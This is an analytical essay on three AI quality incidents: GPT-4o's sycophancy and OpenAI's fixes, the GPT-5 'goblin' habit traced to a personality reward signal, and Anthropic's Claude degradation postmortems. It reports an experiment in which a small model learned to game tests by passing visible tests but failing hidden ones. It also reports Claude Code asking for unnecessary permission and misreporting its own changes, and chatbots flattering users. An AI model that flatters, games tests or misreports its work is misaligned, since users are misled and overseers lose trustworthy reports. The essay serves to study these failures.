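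In one check, the researchers made the tone of a reply more neutral but kept its content, and the results did not change. This is a problem for OpenAI's testers, who had concentrated on tone and style, because a chatbot with a neutral tone could do as much harm by telling people that they were right.

Researchers can measure sycophancy without asking users what they liked. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three such tests:

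- SycEval asks a mathematical or medical question and then disputes the model's correct answer to see whether it gives in.
- A test by Perez and colleagues describes a user's background and beliefs, asks for an opinion, and counts how often the model sides with the user.
- ELEPHANT scores advice on whether it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their premises. It also presents quarrels from each party's side in turn, and a model that absolves both parties has probably flattered one of them.

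These tests don't measure the same thing. The finished version of SmolLM3, a small open model, scored 43% on the first, 92% on the second and 75% on ELEPHANT's advice questions, so whether a model counts as "less sycophantic" depends heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites two further problems: scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something, and researchers usually have an automated judge score the answers without checking that people would agree with it.

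### What critics add to OpenAI's account

Willison called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. The New York Times investigation, published seven months later, contradicts or adds to the second post in several places.

Accounts differ on how specific the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team discussed sycophancy without recording it as a formal finding. If so, OpenAI's statement is accurate but makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

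The two reporters also give more weight to commercial motives. OpenAI's post lists usage patterns among the things that an A/B test measures, but doesn't mention that HH did well on daily user returns. By April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people also come back to a chatbot because it praises them, and the return rate doesn't show which reason applies.

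The rollback may not have solved the problem either. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, which dated from late March. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the March version was already sycophantic, a reward signal introduced in April cannot be the only cause.

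It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it routinely uses to teach its models. In the second, it said that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on this feedback. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if it had previously used the ratings differently, but neither post explains this.

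Research on other models suggests that sycophancy starts well before training on preferences. Yang and colleagues studied three open models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. Once the models had learned from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. SmolLM3's sycophancy score on the ELEPHANT benchmark rose from 41% to 77% when it learned from examples, then fell to 74% when it learned from preferences.

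These models are small, and their preference training used prepared datasets, not the clicks of millions of people using a product, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation of the sudden increase in sycophancy. It suggests that removing the ratings signal would return a model to its previous level, which may be quite high. The paper adds that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers, who choose the training data and benefit when people use a chatbot more.

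Critics also ask why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the model was already supposed to avoid the behaviour under OpenAI's own guidelines.

### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec. It promised to add an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to try a model early, to announce even subtle updates, and to list their known limitations. The first post had promised to put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities.

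The clearest follow-up on testing was OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with its next major model in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This improved on April's procedure because OpenAI was now looking for sycophancy in production traffic instead of asking whether people liked the result.

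OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This rewards the model for avoiding flattery, but it can also teach it to avoid only the kinds that the scoring method recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this worry, though it considers subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a similar point in April, writing that GPT-4o had attracted attention because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". The fall in sycophancy measured in real traffic only partly answers the objection, because a scoring method that misses subtle flattery in training could miss it there too.

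Independent measurements also suggest progress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusional thinking or dependence. Everyday flattery is harder to judge than these dangerous extremes. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier and in another that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT partly agreed with the first claim and answered "Broadly, yes" to the second. This is at most mild sycophancy, and a model that rated the second claim as more accurate would have answered the same way.

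OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes no sycophancy score in its safety results, and the table of contents of *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, lists no section on sycophancy. Both cards cover emotional reliance, for which OpenAI had created a separate test in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company may still test for sycophancy internally, but these two cards don't show whether the 2025 improvement lasted.

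The August card also describes a new conflict between internal tests and evidence from real use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies that complied with policy fell to 0.901, from 0.967 for the previous model, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model, said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025, too, the company had internal warnings but reassuring data from users. This time, however, the online measure counted bad replies, which is much better evidence than users' approval.

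### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. After they protested, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

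OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. The company was also facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model. The campaign group #keep4o (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI (2026) justified it by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand if it counts free users, who could not choose the model. It may also represent many people, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would be 800,000.

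Many of these users said they valued GPT-4o's warmth, so OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models. These controls need not bring the sycophancy back. In the *Science* study, the harm came from what the models told people about their actions, regardless of tone, so a chatbot could in principle be friendly and still tell someone that the cereal café is a bad idea.

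## How goblin metaphors spread through the GPT-5 models

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised ChatGPT's users a choice of default personalities. Training for one of them, "Nerdy", led the company's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the habit spread to answers for people who had never chosen that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause, which took several months. By then the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training.

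### A rise that alarmed nobody

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by checking for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as recurrent expressions or patterns only weakly connected to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

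A 175% rise means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, as Bogdanovici notes in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. That was reasonable if the word was still rare, and a single use in an answer does not harm the reader.

If the word "goblin" was rare, an offline evaluation was probably too small to reveal the change in its use. Production traffic was large enough, and a computer can count words without human judgment. But OpenAI counted uses of "goblin" only because one researcher had happened to see some.

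A word count also needs a fair comparison, since a word may appear more often because people are asking more questions about a new fantasy game. The review of verbal tics recommends comparing a model's text with other writing for a similar purpose and audience. When OpenAI later looked for other creature words, it classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

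### Two thirds of the goblins in one personality

After the launch of GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase, and OpenAI analysed its production traffic again. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Per response, goblin mentions were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent under "Nerdy" as elsewhere.

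The cause had to involve the "Nerdy" personality in particular. If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, OpenAI would have expected mentions of goblins to be spread more evenly, with about 2.5% of them under "Nerdy". A fashion might make goblins somewhat more common in playful answers, but it would be unlikely to make them 78 times as common.

OpenAI suspected that its training for personalities was amplifying the goblin metaphors. The personality's system prompt, which told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", could also have encouraged them. So could its users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than others do. But neither the prompt nor the audience readily explains why goblins had become more common from one release to the next.

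### Tracing the words to a reward signal

OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Using the same task matters because a question about fantasy games will produce more goblins whatever the rewards are. If the goblin answers to a question score higher than the others, the subject cannot be the reason.

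One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, stood out because it favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. It was meant to reward a style that OpenAI had chosen, unlike the ratings signal in the GPT-4o update, which had rewarded whatever users liked.

A signal with no bias toward the creature words would favour them in about half the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the signal favouring the creature words in 16. If the datasets were independent, an unbiased signal would reach 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The percentage does not show how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI does not explain why the signal favoured creatures. The part of the system prompt that it published includes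 an instruction to use playful language but does not mention creatures.

### How the habit spread beyond "Nerdy"

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the "Nerdy" prompt. But the same model also answers without that prompt, so training it in one setting can change its behaviour in others. To check, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

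This is compatible with most goblins appearing under "Nerdy". Suppose goblins appear 780 times per million answers with the "Nerdy" prompt and 10 times per million without it. If both rates triple, to 2,340 and 30, goblins are still 78 times as frequent under "Nerdy", but people who never chose the personality see three times as many as before.

OpenAI also describes a loop through which reused answers can spread and strengthen such a habit:

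1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI includes some of those answers in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. After imitating them, the model uses the word even more readily.

The fourth step can carry the word out of its original setting, because an answer the model wrote under the "Nerdy" prompt may become a training example for a model running without it. The loop can also turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and such answers are twice as likely as others to become examples. Then about 2 in 1,000 examples mention one, and a model that imitates them faithfully will mention goblins at the same rate. After three rounds, the rate is about 8 in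 1,000.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This supports the fourth step but doesn't show how much of the increase that step caused. To measure each contribution, OpenAI would have had to train one model without the reward and another without the reused answers, and its post reports no such experiment.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, outside researchers Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that all contained the word "goblin", using one system prompt throughout each training run. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. When the researchers trained with a playful-mentor prompt instead, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt,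 with a goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

They attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays unless told otherwise. They think this persona influences all the model's other roles. A habit spreads widely if training changes this default. In one test, they taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt, then trained it again under other personas. The average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8.

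OpenAI found that mentions of goblins increased outside "Nerdy" while they were increasing within it. If its models behaved as in the experiment, the mentions might instead have stayed mostly within "Nerdy" until training on the reused answers spread them to the default persona. But the two set-ups differ a lot. Every example in the experiment contained the word, while OpenAI's reward only tilted the scores, and OpenAI's models are presumably far larger. It is therefore hard to say whether the reward or the reused answers mattered more.

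### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired "Nerdy" in mid-March 2026. If people who had used Nerdy then received ordinary answers, goblin mentions should have fallen by about two thirds, and OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering alone might not have been enough, because the reward could have promoted some other mannerism. Bogdanovici still expects a replacement to appear, but that seems less likely now that the reward is gone.

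These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the "Nerdy" personality with it. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality's prompt. The previous models had the habit too, so a rollback would have removed it only if OpenAI had gone back at least as far as the model before GPT-5.1 and given up all the improvements since then.

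This time, employees noticed the goblins before release, as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters, he got something that looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI released the model with an added instruction in Codex not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

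Adding an instruction was a proportionate response to a mild nuisance. An instruction takes effect immediately and costs far less than retraining a model, but it only works in products that include it. It can also cause side effects, as Anthropic found when a line in a system prompt made its model Claude worse at coding. For users who liked the goblins, OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

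### What outsiders could measure

People outside OpenAI discovered the instruction within about a week of GPT-5.5's release. The company published its explanation on 29 April, after the discovery drew a lot of attention, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Users also shared their own examples. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* describes logs from a Google employee in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used the word "goblin" several times in one day. When another user posted an answer about a "performance gremlin", an OpenAI engineer apologised and said he thought the company had already fixed this, according to Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026).

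Anecdotes like these can't establish a rate. Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one, had better data. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Arena found more creature words in GPT-5.5's answers when the model ran without OpenAI's instruction to avoid them. This independently confirms the increase, though not its cause. Exame adds that the increase was especially clear when the model ran without its high-reasoning mode.

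That detail may explain why another outside test failed. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blogger describes trying for about an hour to get GPT models to mention goblins in reply to single questions. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. But the blogger had set reasoning to high throughout, and ten answers without goblins only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 26% for that question. Single questions may also be the wrong test, as one reader of the post saw goblins in every other reply after asking ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and telling it that the goblins were welcome.

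Before OpenAI explained the cause, some outsiders suspected programmers' slang, in which a gremlin is a mysterious fault. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few of the people who rate answers for OpenAI liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. He was right that a reward was involved, but OpenAI blames the reward signal for a personality and doesn't mention raters. Nobody outside the company can check this, because only OpenAI has the reward scores and the training data. OpenAI's account is believable, partly because the company admits a mistake, but it contains no confidence intervals and doesn't estimate how much each possible cause contributed to the increase.

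There seem to be no reports of goblins returning in later models, but people have noticed newer models swearing more. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers an analysis that Connor Frank wrote for the evaluation company Vals. Frank said that models swear when they are stuck, and mostly to themselves. If he is right, counting swear words could help developers find tasks a model struggles with.

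### Habits without a searchable word

At every stage, OpenAI could investigate the goblin metaphors by searching for a word. This is harder when a chatbot becomes slightly overconfident, because no particular word indicates the change.

The developer would have to use an automated judge, which would make mistakes. Suppose overconfidence that matters occurs in 100 of every million replies, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. It flags 10,099 replies, almost all of them false alarms. If the problem grows by 175%, as use of "goblin" did, the judge flags 10,272, a rise of only 1.7%. A slight change in the model's style could easily change the number of false alarms by more than that.

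More harmful habits can spread in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. After training with the helpful-assistant prompt, it cheated in 69.0% of cases under that prompt and 69.5% under others. The researchers added a penalty during training that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to its original ones. This reduced cheating under other prompts to 10.7% and goblins to 4.5%. Developers can use the penalty without knowing which habit to look for, so it could help with side effects that can't be found by searching for a word. They would still have to show that it works on much larger models and doesn't suppress improvements they want to spread.

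*the goblins are the paperclips* compares the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues the narrow goal of making paperclips, with catastrophic results. In both, a narrow objective has effects far outside its intended setting. But the post acknowledges that the catastrophic version also requires autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources, and nothing in OpenAI's evidence suggests that its models were trying to bring about more goblins. OpenAI let the habit continue for months partly because it looked harmless, so the case can't show how long a dangerous habit would go unnoticed.

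User complaints about overfamiliarity led to the first check, but overfamiliarity can't be found by searching for a particular word. OpenAI's post explains the goblins in detail but doesn't report whether its models became less overfamiliar.

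## Two periods of degraded answers from Claude

OpenAI could trace its goblin problem by counting a specific word. Anthropic had less specific evidence in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, when users complained that its chatbot Claude had become worse. Each time, the company eventually found three separate faults, most of them side effects of work to make Claude faster or cheaper to run.

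The dates below come from two Anthropic postmortems (reports engineers write after a failure): *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | Worse answers, for some people again and again |
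| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August to 2 September, depending on the model | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | Inconsistent quality, as Claude sometimes could not pick the most probable word |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
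| Caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits that ran out early |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Poorer code |

### Wrong servers, stray characters and a missing word

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers for very long requests, of up to a million tokens (words or word fragments). From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the Claude model Sonnet 4 were short ones misrouted to these servers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, which sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. For customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the share never exceeded 0.18%. Anthropic did not explain in its postmortem why the long-request servers gave worse answers to short requests.

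Averages understate what some users went through because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so the server that answers a user's first request will probably answer the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If each request is routed independently, about 330 people get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one. If every follow-up goes to the same server as the first request, 8 people get 50 bad answers each. The real pattern was in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

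Stickiness also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Someone who gets one bad answer will probably try again and forget about it. The eight unlucky people in the example have good reason to think Claude is broken, but when they complain online, 992 others can truthfully reply that it works for them.

The corrupted output came from a faulty configuration on one kind of chip, Google's TPU. An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic rolled the change back and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

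The compiler fault was the hardest to find. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random from the most likely ones. On TPUs, several chips share this calculation. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token could then be left out of the draw. If Claude is completing "2 + 2 =" and gives "4" a probability of 97%, losing "4" means it has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 3%, nearly all of which are wrong.

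Engineers had noticed a case of this in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This depended on how many requests the chips were handling at once, on unrelated operations before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers confirmed the bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, and found complaints about Opus 3 that fitted it. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation, which by then was only slightly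 slower.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults were all in the software around the models. Claude Code can read, write and run a programmer's code over many steps, and the model reasons in writing between them. An effort setting controls how much it reasons. When Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to "high", and some users complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, Claude was much faster on most tasks at "medium" and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic made "medium" the default on 4 March and told users in a dialog box.

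Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices to make the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. It had foreseen the loss of quality but misjudged how much its customers would mind.

The caching bug was a mistake. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with every request. To avoid processing all of it each time, Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of the processed text, called a cache, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. If the user returns after that, the whole conversation has to be processed again and counts toward their usage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which the first message after an hour's break in a 900,000-token conversation could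 use up a significant part of the user's limit.

Anthropic's remedy was to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, so that there was less to process. But after the first deletion, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude's changes to the code stayed in its context, but less and less of the reasoning behind them did. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a step, the software deleted even the reasoning for the current task. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people hit their usage limits early.

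Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. A new line in the system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in its final reply unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the new line. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, but it says wordiness makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so the limit may have cut text that the model needed for working things out.

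### Why the overall figures hardly moved

A company that monitors thumbs-down ratings would barely see a fault like the misrouted requests. Suppose 2% of rated replies normally get a thumbs-down, and the fault doubles this to 4% in the 0.8% of traffic that it affects. The overall rate then rises by

0.008 × 2 percentage points = 0.016 percentage points,

from 2% to 2.016%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 12 million rated replies from before the fault and another 12 million from after it. In the worst hour, with 16% of traffic affected, the overall rate would be 2.32%, and about 32,000 ratings on each side would do.

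More data only helps up to a point, because the rate also changes for other reasons, such as students returning from holiday or a popular video bringing in many beginners. If these move the rate by 0.05 points from week to week, that variation hides a rise of 0.016 points, however many people vote. In both years, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

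Comparing the right groups is far more efficient than collecting more ratings. To detect the difference between 4% for misrouted requests and 2% for the rest, the company needs only about 1,140 ratings from each group. But it is hard to know which groups to compare. Engineers could divide the traffic by server, chip, model, software version or session length, and if they try 100 divisions, about five will show a "significant" difference by chance. On 29 August 2025, Anthropic's engineers saw complaints jump but did not immediately connect them to the load balancing change, which looked routine.

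Overlapping causes made this worse. From 26 March to 7 April 2026, the caching bug and the lower default effort were both active, and some users had one problem, some had both and some had neither. Usage limits were even more confusing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had deliberately shortened the life of some cached text on 6 March. On 26 March, the day it introduced the caching bug, it announced that weekday sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and expected about 7% of users to hit a limit they would not have hit before. A customer whose allowance ran out early therefore had at least three possible explanations: the bug, the shorter cache life and the peak-hour change.

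Staff might have noticed the problems, but many were using a separate version of Claude Code for testing new features. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the caching bug hard to reproduce. An unrelated change to the display of Claude's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause once it was looking for the bug.

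The company calls sessions left idle for over an hour a corner case. Willison (2026) disagrees in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 such sessions open as he wrote and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. He is a heavy user and perhaps not typical, but heavy users are the most likely to leave a long job and come back to it. A test that runs each task without leaving the session idle will never trigger the bug.

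### What engineers may read

Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 these limits kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify and reproduce the bugs.

The limits are worth having because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in their employers' code. But they make some faults harder to detect than others. A program can count Thai characters in English answers without any person reading them, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. Forgetfulness is harder to detect because an engineer has to follow a long session to see that Claude is repeating itself. Anthropic therefore asks users for examples. They can report a session with a command in Claude Code or press thumbs-down in the chat apps. In 2025 the company promised to build tools that make better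 use of such reports without weakening privacy.

Users can read their own records without these restrictions. The most detailed outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. She examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads a file or runs a command. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) summarises her finding that Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once. TechRadar adds that the number of times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day afterwards.

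Laurenzo was right that something had changed, but the three faults don't explain everything she measured. She dated the decline in Claude's reasoning to February, before any of the faults began. Cherny replied that a February update had only hidden the reasoning from view. That may explain why her estimates of how much Claude was reasoning fell, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files. He also pointed out that since 9 February Opus 4.6 had been adjusting how much it reasoned for each task, which might explain part of the early change.

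### How many tasks reveal a small drop

Offline evaluations avoid the privacy problem because the company writes the tasks, but in 2025 they were too noisy to help much. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can write broken code, fix it and still pass the task. A mistake like this makes a user wait longer and pay for more tokens, but it doesn't lower the evaluation score.

Smaller drops also take more tasks to detect. If a change lowers Claude's pass rate on an evaluation from 70% to 67%, engineers need about 3,760 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether its "3%" means percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. If it means 3% of the earlier score, the pass rate falls to 67.9%, and engineers need about 7,600 tasks for each version. The 3/p rule doesn't apply here because the old version already failed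 30% of the tasks.

Engineers can use fewer tasks if they give both versions the same ones. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't show a difference between them, so engineers can concentrate on the rest. Suppose 6.5% of tasks pass only with the old version and 3.5% pass only with the new one. The pass rate still falls by three points, but now about 870 tasks are enough. The reduction depends on how consistent the model is. Claude may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even though nothing has changed, and if its results on the two runs were completely unrelated, using the same tasks would not reduce the number needed.

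Anthropic does not report how many tasks were in the evaluation that showed the drop, or how many other evaluations it ran. Someone who runs 20 evaluations should expect one to look significant by chance. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though the two results are not independent if both models did the same tasks. Removing one line from a prompt has almost no downside, so Anthropic was sensible to do it before it was certain.

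Outsiders have also set up trackers. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. It uses the public program, so product changes affect it just as they affect customers. It records running time and tool calls as well as the pass rate, which could reveal a model that still solves the tasks but needs more attempts. With 50 tasks, however, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400.

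The length limit lasted four days. In that time the tracker would have run 200 tasks, enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it would almost certainly have missed a three-point drop. A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% level will also raise about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model never changes.

In one well-known mistake of this kind, the makers of a benchmark called BridgeBench announced on 12 April 2026 that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. As VentureBeat reports, the software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30. On the 6 tasks common to both, Claude's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. None of the three faults was active at the time of the announcement, because Anthropic had already restored the higher effort setting and fixed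 the caching bug, and had not yet added the length limit.

### Users as the alarm

In both periods, users noticed the problem before Anthropic detected it in its own measurements. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, and the company opened an investigation late that month. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes the company's first public notice, about a fault that had affected some Opus requests for 56.5 hours. He thought the notice was notable because complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded, and because Anthropic had said it does not change a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without giving the model a new version number. That assurance was apparently true in both years, but it gave customers little protection because all six faults lay outside the weights.

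By September, according to The Decoder, developers had been complaining for weeks about faulty code, ignored instructions and inaccurate accounts of what Claude had changed. In *Model output quality* (2025), posted on its status page, Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. In 2026 it again credited people who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Specific reports are important because an engineer who reads "Claude put a Thai word in my answer" knows where to look, whereas "Claude feels dumber" could describe any of the six faults, a harder task than usual, or a bad day.

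Relying on users to report problems is also slow, and it works only if someone is paying attention. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude can see and correct a bad answer, while in an automated process the mistake may surface only three tasks later. As customers give Claude longer tasks, they will read less of what it writes, and Anthropic will have to rely more on its own measurements.

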